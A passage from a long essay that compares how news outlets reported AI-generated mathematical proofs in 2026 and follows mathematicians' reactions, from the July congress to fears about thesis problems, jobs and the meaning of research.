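| Stated source | OpenAI's proof | None |
| Main errors | The problem has "passed into history"; experts checked the proof only after the announcement | The final answer has apparently arrived; people could check every step of older computer proofs |

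Chen is the reassuring voice in chip.pl's article, which gives no hint that black boxes bother him, and the main critic in the other. His remarks are compatible, since someone can find AI useful and still object to black boxes, and his background makes it likely that he holds both views. He chaired UT Austin's mathematics department from 2017 to 2024, and his university profile, *Thomas Chen*, lists quantum field theory among his research interests, along with the mathematical foundations of deep learning and interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside an AI model.

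The two articles also raise mostly different worries. Kowal writes about people losing their place in mathematics and doesn't mention black boxes or nonsensical output. Oslobođenje writes about whether anyone can rely on the machine and doesn't mention authorship or training.

### The missing original

Two newsrooms in Warsaw and Sarajevo are unlikely to have independently picked the same mathematical physicist in Texas, on the same day, for a story that was two months old. The passages on Alon are also very similar. In both, he calls the result the most spectacular one and says that AI is already changing mathematical research and that new proofs produced with its help are becoming more common. This suggests a common source, probably in English and probably from mid-July, shortly before Telegraf's article.

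No such article has come to light in any language. The closest match for Alon's words is in Quanta Magazine (2026), where he says that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". That article dates from 3 August, two weeks too late to be the source, but it makes it more believable that the Polish and Bosnian versions report his opinion correctly. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), from 14 June, is an earlier candidate, in which Alon praises a "spectacular solution". In Oslobođenje, however, he makes the stronger claim that this is the most spectacular single result. Hulick's article of 8 June matches some of the themes, but if it were the source, it would be odd for the retellings to appear more than five weeks later and within two days of each other.

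Without the original, nobody can be certain what each writer kept, dropped or made more forceful. If both worked from a single interview with Chen, Kowal left out Chen's main objection and Oslobođenje left out his hopes for AI as a research tool. They may instead have used two different articles that quoted the same people. Oslobođenje is the better source for Chen's opinion of black boxes because it quotes him directly, while Kowal paraphrases. But Chen presumably spoke English, so the quotation is a translation.

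The word "panicking" probably comes from chip.pl. The three headlines variously describe the mathematicians as unhappy, warning, or panicking. If a common source had mentioned panic, Telegraf or Oslobođenje would have had good reason to repeat such a strong word. This is only a guess from three headlines, but it fits the gap between Kowal's headline and text.

### Is the problem "finally closed"?

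According to the summary line of Kranjčević's article, reviewers later confirmed the result, and one of the longest-standing open problems in combinatorial geometry is now "finally closed". Kowal also writes that the problem has passed into history. Oslobođenje is vaguer, but writes that the final answer was missing for a long time, which implies that it has now been found.

The model settled the conjecture but not the problem. The two are easy to confuse because people often use the words interchangeably. "Solved" is defensible if it refers to the conjecture, but "closed" is harder to defend.

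The Russian security news site SecurityLab avoided this error a few days later, while also writing for a general audience. Antipov (2026), in *В математике начинается новая эпоха*, explains that the counterexample refuted the conjecture without closing the original problem, and that the exact growth rate is still unknown. He explains this accurately despite a fairly dramatic headline about decades-old conjectures falling one after another and a joke beneath it about neural networks being to blame again. He also tells readers that mathematicians still obtain most new results on their own, and that people disproved the sum-product conjecture using the idea from OpenAI's proof.

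English-language outlets made the same mistake as Telegraf, or at least encouraged readers to make it. The Breaking Math podcast episode *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* has the mistake in its title, although its description explains that the model had found a way to beat the square grid.

Kowal and Kranjčević also get the order of events wrong. Both say experts confirmed the proof after OpenAI announced it, but the nine mathematicians had read it beforehand. "Later confirmed" isn't completely false, because other checks did come later, including the one in Lean in June. But it suggests that OpenAI announced an unchecked proof, which is closer to what happened with the Erdős problems in October 2025. The word "reviewers" may also mislead readers into thinking a journal chose the mathematicians, when OpenAI did.

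Two smaller claims in Kowal's article need correcting. He writes that mathematicians had produced dozens of partial proofs and improvements. They did prove many related results, but they had made almost no progress on the question itself since 1984. When he asks about authorship, he also assumes that scientists "only verified" the proof. By July they had also simplified it, strengthened the result and used the idea elsewhere, though this doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

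Oslobođenje has fewer errors. It gives the correct date of the announcement and names OpenAI in the text. If anything, it is too cautious about the proof, saying that it solved the problem "according to researchers' claims" even though a computer had already checked it. It correctly says that thousands of people had signed the Leiden Declaration. Leiden University (2026) counted more than 2,300 signatories in June, including the physicist and former Dutch education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf. By August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* put the number above 3,000.

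The weakest point in Oslobođenje's report is its claim that scientists could follow the algorithm and check every step in older computer proofs, whereas modern AI models often give results without explaining how they found them. Antipov describes computer proofs with petabytes of data, which no human could read through. OpenAI's proof, by comparison, is easy to check by hand. Chen objects to the fact that how the model came up with it remains hidden.

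### How the story sounded in May and June

When the result was new, Scientific American called it AI's biggest breakthrough in mathematics so far, and Smithsonian magazine wrote of a "clever solution" to a puzzle. A week after the announcement, Understanding AI explained why the problem suited a machine. These articles were mainly about the mathematics and what the model had done, and English-language coverage at the time did not describe the reaction as panic.

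Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* is almost the opposite of the chip.pl headline. It is an interview with Will Sawin, who received OpenAI's email late on a Friday night or early Saturday. He thought about it all weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving the result. According to the second half of the headline, he "couldn't leave it alone". The quotation marks around "disproved" are a small error in the other direction, because they cast doubt on a proof that Sawin had read and found correct.

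Physics World reported both uproar and interest among mathematicians at the end of May. It discussed the unit distance conjecture together with Erdős problem 1196, for which GPT-5.4 had earlier found a proof less than a page long. People working on that problem had started from Erdős's own approach, which used probability theory, but the model took a different one. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, said that the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

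In June the coverage turned to consequences. Hulick's article on guardrails appeared on the 8th, and The Washington Post's piece followed on the 14th. Both are serious and somewhat worried, but the people in them make demands and argue with each other rather than panic. Breaking Math invited Daniel Litt, who had checked the proof, to discuss the question "Should Mathematicians Be Worried?"

The worries in the July articles were not new, and English-language readers had already seen several of them in June. The chip.pl versions differed mainly in how strongly they were worded.

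Stronger language appeared in English a few days later. Fortune published Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, on 21 July, and at the end of the month The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* included the phrase "dread and amazement". But both articles were about a newer AI result on the Jacobian conjecture. That news broke on Sunday 19 July, the day after Kowal's article, so it can't explain his headline. Anyone who searched for the story a week later would have found all these articles together, and could easily have mistaken the dread in Fortune and The Week for a reaction to the unit distance proof.

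### Old news that kept coming back

On 20 July, two days after the chip.pl article, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* appeared on the blog Xena (2026). It surveys recent counterexamples, starting with the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician who wrote it called the result "now old news" and explained that he had to start somewhere.

The press treated the solution as news for much longer. On 2 August, an article by Tsavalos (2026) on the Greek site iefimerida, *Οι επιστήμονες έμειναν άφωνοι*, said scientists were "left speechless" by it. On 3 November, the American technology site BGR published Garland (2026), *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, which still used the word "just". Its summary line advises readers to ask for proof when AI companies announce a breakthrough. OpenAI had published the proof on the day of its announcement, more than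 five months earlier.

The code of BGR's page lists the source of the idea as "SEO Keyword Tools", meaning software that shows what people are typing into search engines, which may help explain why such an old story keeps returning. The code also names a separate person who approved the headline. Chip.pl and Telegraf have published nothing similar about their own articles, so it is unknown whether they chose the story for the same reason. There was no development in the unit distance problem in mid-July that would explain three articles in two days.

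## How did further AI results in July change the mood?

Two other famous problems made news in July. On 10 July, OpenAI announced an AI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks. On 19 July, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. So when mathematicians gathered in Philadelphia on 23 July for their largest congress, they were reacting to a series of results.

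### A two-page proof

A graph is a set of dots joined by lines, called edges. According to the cycle double cover conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a list of closed loops that together run along each edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge that is the only connection between two parts of the graph, so a loop that crosses it has no other way back. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a list, because every edge borders two faces.

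Most reports called the problem 50 years old because several mathematicians posed it independently in the 1970s. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter by the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old. That would make it about as old as Erdős's problem.

The argument in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is about two pages long. It only needs to consider graphs in which three edges meet at every vertex. In the 1970s, François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick independently proved that one can label the edges of such a graph with three-bit strings other than 000 so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000 (adding bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0). The model's proof replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by exactly that label. For example, if the labels at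 a vertex are 100, 010 and 110, the pairs can be {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110}, so that each string used at that vertex appears twice.

If this works at every vertex, the edges whose pair contains 000 form separate loops, because a path that arrives at a vertex along one such edge can leave along exactly one other. The same is true of the remaining seven strings. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies in exactly two of these eight sets of loops, as the conjecture requires. (Scientific American wrote that eight loops are always enough, but each of the eight sets can contain many loops.)

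Finding suitable pairs at one vertex is easy, but both ends of an edge must give it the same pair. The proof turns this condition into a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1. Such a system lacks a solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. The model ruled this out by showing that the sum that would have to be 1 counts certain edges once at each end, so it is even and equals 0 modulo 2.

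The paper is dated 9 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the company timed the announcement to coincide with the full public release of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the model it used in May was internal.

OpenAI also released the full instructions in *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. Its staff let the model run up to 64 agents at once and told it to keep most of them unaware of the currently favoured approach, so that they would not all get stuck in the same place. Other agents had to look for flaws in every candidate proof. The staff barred the model from searching for a solution online and from replying that the problem was open, and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The model needed just under an hour, according to The Decoder's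 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

They also told the model to assume that a proof existed, whereas the prompt for the unit distance problem had left open whether Erdős was right. In the terms of Gowers's comment from May, this was a hint, though probably a small one, because mathematicians had mostly been trying to prove the conjecture anyway.

Outside mathematicians soon confirmed the proof. Carmesin wrote in *The cycle double cover theorem*, a guest post on the blog Matroid Union, that it is correct. He had checked it in Lean with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur. Krystal Guo had separately checked the core of the argument, and OpenAI had produced its own Lean version. Sang-il Oum published an explanation, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026). Geelen (2026) rewrote the argument on 20 July in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double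 Cover Theorem*, mainly to make it clear to himself, and ended with the word "Checkmate!" By the end of July, other mathematicians had built on the theorem in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026).

The first comments were mostly cheerful. Noga Alon told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short and that AI tools were already changing mathematical research. A few days later, Chip.pl and Oslobođenje attributed very similar words to him in their articles about the May result, so part of what they printed may come from a comment on a different proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspected that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep it unsolved by discouraging students and experts from spending time on it. He expected that more "hard" problems would prove to have easy solutions.

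Thomas Bloom called it "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s. He imagined that a mathematician would try the most natural labelling, see the equations fail and give up, whereas an AI would keep trying small variations. He compared the result with the unit distance disproof, which he thought had also needed only existing theory and a lot of patience and belief. He guessed that only a small proportion of open problems are like this. Like Marcus and Wood in May, he noted that outsiders hear only about the successes.

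### A counterexample that fits in a post

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a few numbers into new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space anywhere, so one can undo it near any given point. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The one-variable case is easy, because the determinant is then the slope, and a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line such as 2x + 1. In 1998 the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put the general question on his list of 18 problems for the next century.

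Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, refuted the conjecture for three variables in a post on X. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he thanked his "close friend akhil" for asking about the problem and his "other close friend fable" for working during the football World Cup final. Akhil is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, and Fable is Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The post went up on Sunday 19 July in the United States, but some sources date it to 20 July because it was already 2:19 a.m. Universal Time, according to *Various and Sundry*, a post on a Columbia University blog.

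The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

New Scientist, quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture*, counted 216 characters. A reader has only two things to check, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out both. The first is the determinant. Calculating it by hand takes nine derivatives, but algebra software can do it in a moment. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

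The second is that the map sends different points to the same place. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. At the second point, for example, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first of the three formulas gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. People can check this without knowing how Fable found the map or trusting Anthropic, whereas checking the unit distance counterexample had taken specialists in number theory.

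Machine checks followed within hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has devoted much of his career to the proof-checking program Lean, told Roytburg that when he woke up on Monday, someone had already checked the result in Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it the same day with Isabelle, another proof-checking program.

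One can extend the counterexample to any larger number of variables by leaving the extra ones unchanged. The conjecture is still open for two variables. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records how quickly others built on the post. A mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and on 23 July David Speyer gave a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. In September, van den Essen, who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, described a simple route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

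### Unsettled, delighted and unimpressed

Reacting to the Jacobian result, Mathew, who had suggested the problem, called the moment "a very rapid and very unsettling change", especially for junior mathematicians. Roytburg's headline in Fortune on 21 July described mathematicians in general as grappling with the change. The word "dread", which The Week later repeated, is Roytburg's own.

Buzzard, the other mathematician she interviewed, was thrilled: "I think it's a great time to be alive, personally." Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought this was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant part so far. If so, it surpassed the unit distance disproof, which had been the biggest for the previous two months.

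According to The Week, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said that the counterexample had not changed his view of what AI can do. He said it "tells us essentially nothing", except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can. He compared the result to Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet stating that cancer can be cured. Blumberg said that Smale had valued the problem because he expected a solution to teach mathematicians something.

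Mathew made a milder version of the same complaint. One can check that the counterexample is correct, he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The formula did lead mathematicians to explanations they could understand. Speyer published his geometric explanation two days after Mathew's remark appeared, and others worked on the same question. Terence Tao had already gone through the counterexample on his blog, What's new, on 21 July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits a geometric account to a comment that Andy Jiang posted one day after Alpöge's announcement. That account was itself found with AI.

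Alberto (2026) reports in The Algorithmic Bridge that Tao also considered it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found the map by brute force. This counts against Blumberg's suggestion that the machine's advantage was that it could work through many polynomials. But Blumberg's wider point holds, since proving the conjecture would have required a reason why all such maps are reversible, while disproving it required only one map that isn't.

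Alberto's timeline has two more such posts that month. On 23 July Dmitry Rybin announced that the 30-year-old Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture was false, and on 30 July Philip Marathon wrote that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was false too.

*Various and Sundry* said AI was starting to have a major positive impact on mathematics, citing the Jacobian result, but the opposite effect on theoretical physics. Within 13 hours of Alpöge's post, somebody had submitted an almost entirely AI-written paper that claimed to draw conclusions about quantum field theory from the result. *Various and Sundry* called the paper completely worthless, but hard to tell apart from much other work in the field.

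### Tsimerman's reasons for worry

Yu Deng, John Pardon, Hong Wang and Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medals at the opening of the congress on 23 July. At the press conference afterwards, Tsimerman, who had commented on the unit distance proof in May, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

Tsimerman explained his worry in an interview with Quanta Magazine, published the same day. In 2025 AI was still struggling with high-school competition problems, and a year later it was producing research. He expected it to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. The article treats the unit distance disproof as the high point so far and doesn't mention the two July results.

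He had already acted on this forecast. He no longer took graduate students, because a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that would not exist by the time they finished. He was organizing events to prepare mathematicians for the change instead of ordinary conferences. He had also moved his research towards AI safety, where he thought mathematicians could study how groups of AI agents behave and prove that such systems will not act in unintended ways. He argued that people needed "a very high level of assurance" because the stakes were so high.

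Tsimerman's worry is also personal. He loves solving hard problems and being first to solve them. Many mathematicians talk about truth and beauty, but in his experience, "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." He isn't sure that he or others like him will find enough meaning in the work to continue if machines win every time. He had made this point on X in early May, before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so neither that proof nor the July results prompted it.

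The usual objection to such forecasts is that solving problems is only part of mathematics. Buzzard told Roytburg that attempts to get machines to ask mathematical questions had produced "abysmal" results that were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Others doubted that AI could build theories. Tsimerman answered that doubt the day after the ceremony, in an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He said people had first claimed that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could handle contests but never research. In his medal lecture a few days later, he predicted that AI would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. He told the audience that some version of mathematics as it exists today would be lost, and that "it's ok to grieve that."

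The two July results made it more plausible that AI would soon outdo people at well-posed problems. But people had posed both problems decades earlier, so neither result tested whether AI can ask good questions. Greg Burnham, who measures AI's mathematical abilities at the research organization Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that mathematicians too often judge current abilities without considering where they are heading. He also thought the evidence up to then was consistent with AI going on to have fundamentally new ideas, or with it reaching a limit before it did.

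Tsimerman's new employer, OpenAI, benefits when a Fields medallist predicts that its products will be superhuman, so readers have reason to be wary. But he had publicly expressed doubts about the future of problem solving before his job was announced. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to steer people into AI safety.

Some colleagues were angry about the move, and one anonymous professor insulted him in an interview with Coda Story. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning quoted by BetaKit, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) describes the move as temporary and says he remains a professor in Toronto, but mistakenly gives his new employer as Google DeepMind.

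### The congress in Philadelphia

AI would have dominated the congress even without the unit distance proof. On 4 May, more than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026) listed panels on AI and a lecture by Tao. The new results made the discussion more urgent.

At the same press conference as Tsimerman, Yu Deng said he was more optimistic. He expected mathematicians to supply the theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details. As AI improved, he thought, mathematicians would count more of the work as technical detail, and the joy of mathematics would remain. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia and was surprised by how many held similar views. Many of them used AI mainly to find their way around unfamiliar literature. Deng and the others were speaking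 after both July results, about AI in general rather than about any single proof.

In his public lecture on 24 July, Tao assumed that AI would keep improving and asked what mathematicians want from their work. He argued that solving a problem used to serve several goals at once, such as understanding the world and building a community around a question, but that AI could now serve one of these goals at the expense of the others. He compared the situation to the crisis of the early 20th century, when paradoxes and Gödel's incompleteness theorems shook the foundations of mathematics and the subject came out stronger. Freiberger and Thomas, who edit the mathematics magazine *Plus*, felt somewhat more optimistic after Tao's lecture than they had after Tsimerman's announcement and lecture.

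In a panel discussion on 26 July that appears in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University called the unit distance counterexample from May brilliant and said it would have been a great contribution from a human. He was most interested that people had used its ideas to disprove the sum-product conjecture about a week later. He hoped this was the start of a golden age in which mathematicians learn from such proofs, though he also thought AI companies valued theorems mainly as marketing.

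Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said in the same discussion that he was "absolutely not alarmed" by AI's scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He was not talking about the unit distance proof. He did worry about young mathematicians, and above all about people using AI as an excuse to cut science funding.

The people at the congress did not represent the whole profession, so reports from it may have left out some of the angriest critics. More than 2,600 people had signed a petition to boycott it. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto and Tarik Aougab of Haverford College started the petition in March because of the war in Iran, growing authoritarianism in the United States and the risks to visiting academics. Varma, who strongly opposes the AI companies' use of mathematics, also complained that these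 companies were invited while most African mathematicians who tried to attend could not get visas.

Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, gave the most direct reply to Tsimerman's fear of losing the point of the work, though without naming him. He told the audience on the 26th that when he started graduate school, he met people much better at mathematics than he was and realized he would never catch up, but he was happy to spend his life on it anyway. A student starting in 2026 would also have to find someone willing to fund a life in mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians were generally the more anxious ones.

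## Do mathematicians expect to lose their work?

In early August, about 40 leading mathematicians spent a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, discussing what people would do once AI became "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. The phrase is from Jacob Tsimerman, one of the organizers. They had planned the meeting for months, but it took place just after OpenAI announced ten new results on 1 August. The meeting was off the record, but several participants later spoke publicly in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

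Daniel Litt, who had checked the unit distance proof in May, gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In the worst case he described, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts, and their expertise is "totally lost". Litt thinks this is unlikely, but said mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who also helped organize the meeting, described milder futures. Mathematics could become more like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem, or more like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. Mathematicians could also become like museum curators, choosing from what AI discovers. Andrew Sutherland wondered whether mathematicians were "the canaries in the coal mine" for other professions. Tsimerman said that the aim was to start a dialogue, and that mathematicians don't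 agree on what they want.

In the futures Bubeck describes, people still have work, though much of it is not what they trained for. The fear of losing one's job therefore covers several concerns. Some worry that universities might cut posts and grants, or that a student's thesis problem might be solved before the thesis is finished. Others expect to keep their salaries but lose the satisfaction of proving a result first, or to spend their time choosing and explaining results that machines have found.

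### What could experienced mathematicians still do?

Later in August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author replied to the gloom about the meeting in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026). They argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They divided AI's results into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques where experts had not thought of using them, as with number theory in the unit distance problem. They said AI had not identified the objects central to a question and built a substantial new theory around them.

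The evidence up to then supported them. One of OpenAI's ten August results was a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite ones can approximate. Scientific American reported that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". He told The Washington Post that new concepts had emerged only when people worked on the proof.

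On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the others were general proofs. This doesn't refute the essay, because a general proof can also rely on known techniques. Jared Lichtman thought that these proofs used known techniques in ingenious ways, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a trick from his own papers in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", but he still called the solutions deeply creative. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of "clever new ideas" in the papers and also argued for keeping human understanding central.

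Schneier's second category is also so broad that a result can belong there and still be beyond what most experts could have done.

The essay also mentioned Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August the attempt had produced only a result on a related problem. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis after about six weeks of work, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians. A month earlier, Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle it together around 2050. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and people had not yet had time to understand it when DeepTech's report appeared on 23 November, so it was too early to tell whether the proof contained a new theory of the kind that Schneier and his co-author had found missing.

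The essay's comparison of who is better at solving well-posed problems was out of date within two months. Its point about building theories is harder to test and may still hold. The authors never claimed that the point would last, and guessed that AI would acquire this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later". Sauer warned colleagues against this sort of defence, because protecting only what currently seems human would leave mathematicians with an ever smaller role. Even if the point holds, it is more comforting for professors than for students, who usually begin with small, well-defined problems.

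### Losing a thesis problem

In March, a PhD student who blogs as seewoo5 advised others early in their careers not to worry too much. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, seewoo5 (2026) added that the advice might be outdated for anyone reading it after that month. On 2 August, the day after OpenAI's ten results, Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". According to Coda Story, she had spent the day learning that top mathematicians she knew were "crashing out".

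The October release made the worry about students much more common. The unit distance proof in May had settled one famous question, and students working on almost anything else could carry on as before. But when Xiaolei Wu looked at the October release's section on group theory, he found "almost all the major open problems in my field". His signed response appears in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI, began two days after the release.

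Henry Bradford wrote there that his greatest worry was how to develop the next generation. People need years of effort before they can contribute anything new, and he feared that bright young people might no longer have an incentive to make that effort. Henry Wilton argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians have built up over decades or even centuries. They give researchers long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and he thought OpenAI was willing to destroy that resource for money.

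The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported the same split between admiration and alarm. Alex Kontorovich said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The article also said experts expected the upheaval to affect graduate students most. Signal Desk mentioned colleagues whose grant proposals the release had wiped out, and PhD students whose dissertation problems might vanish overnight.

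OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and solved fewer than one in ten. Most of the major problems it tried remained open. But a typical thesis problem is smaller than these, which probably makes it easier for AI too, and anyone with a subscription can try AI on it.

Some young researchers say they have already lost work to AI. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a PhD, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). In one account, a visiting student heard a group present unfinished work and then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems, which the group had deliberately been working on with little AI. Another respondent had seen collaborators' papers "killed by concurrent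 AI work" after the August announcement about non-sofic groups. A third had given up at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a problem that AI would then solve in one attempt.

Students have responded by becoming more secretive. Several no longer like to discuss unfinished work, and one advised against listing open questions at the end of a paper, a traditional way of inviting others to continue the work. Another said it has become impossible to publish a partial result, because somebody may quickly publish the full one. Students who keep a problem secret also get less help with it.

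Established researchers can lose problems too. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes spending over two years looking for an object with collaborators before a colleague found it with an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster. However, the mathematician had recently solved a decades-old problem about symmetric networks without AI, and two colleagues then admitted they had tried language models on it and failed.

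Companies also encourage people to look for such problems. From 30 October, Caltech hosted a Mathathon, where participants tried to solve open research problems by prompting AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were to supply AI credits worth $2 million. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objected that such results damage the careers of people who are close to proving the same thing. It said that mathematicians normally take care not to beat a colleague to the last step, but that AI companies do not.

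Small problems also serve as training. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could have done them easily, but doing them gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent recommends giving such projects to students even when ChatGPT could do them. This would protect the training, but the results still wouldn't count for much on the job market.

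### Fewer posts and grants

The financial argument is that if a machine can prove theorems for less, universities and governments may pay fewer people to do it. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between AI use for a professor and a postdoc grant costing twenty times as much, and did not trust the administrator to choose well.

The October figures make this comparison look realistic. Leech and colleagues estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem cost about $1,000 to $11,000, far less than employing a postdoc for a year. But this excludes the cost of paying people to check and explain the proof, and a postdoc gains experience that a funder may want to pay for.

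Some respondents thought the number of jobs could just as easily rise, since keeping up with AI might take more mathematicians. Others worried less about getting a job than about what they would be doing in it five or ten years later. One feared that AI would let universities justify hiring fewer people. At the July congress, Ravi Vakil had made a similar point about science funding.

Even if the number of posts stays the same, hiring committees will find it harder to choose between candidates. Mathematicians have traditionally shown their ability by publishing proofs. One respondent asked how a committee would recognize a good candidate if AI could reproduce the candidate's papers, and pointed out that senior professors had proved themselves before this was a problem. Others feared that committees would now expect dozens of papers, which would favour applicants who could afford the strongest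 models. DeepTech reported that about 17% of the respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asked for job listings in the current hiring season to specify which activities the department expected to stay valuable, and for committees to give these activities real weight. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, who both teach at MIT, proposed relying less on papers and more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work. They expect AI to reorient the profession without making mathematicians obsolete. These proposals would help departments choose between candidates, but would not by themselves fund more posts.

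### Being first, and finding out for oneself

Tsimerman's fear of losing the pleasure of winning is unrelated to income, and other well-established mathematicians share some of it. Timothy Gowers twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved on its first attempt. According to The Decoder, he was glad to see the problems solved but did not enjoy having "the rug pulled out" from under him. Nicholas Williams wrote after the October release that it felt like the end of an era in which solving problems distinguished mathematicians from other people, and that this was sad for those who like solving them.

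An anonymous PhD student described a different loss in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student had decided to leave academia after the doctorate, and wrote that neither job security nor AI's superior ability was the reason. The student loved spending weeks on a technical step, failing, going for a walk and trying again, and slowly seeing why the solution had to look as it did. Some established mathematicians were now celebrating that AI would relieve them of this work.

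Some mathematicians take comfort that people can still work like this in private, as they still play chess. Kirwin Hampshire called this false reassurance in a Substack post in late July. The Decoder quotes his comparison with an author in a library that already contains every conceivable masterpiece. Hampshire thought the author would probably keep writing, but he saw no reason to put anyone through that.

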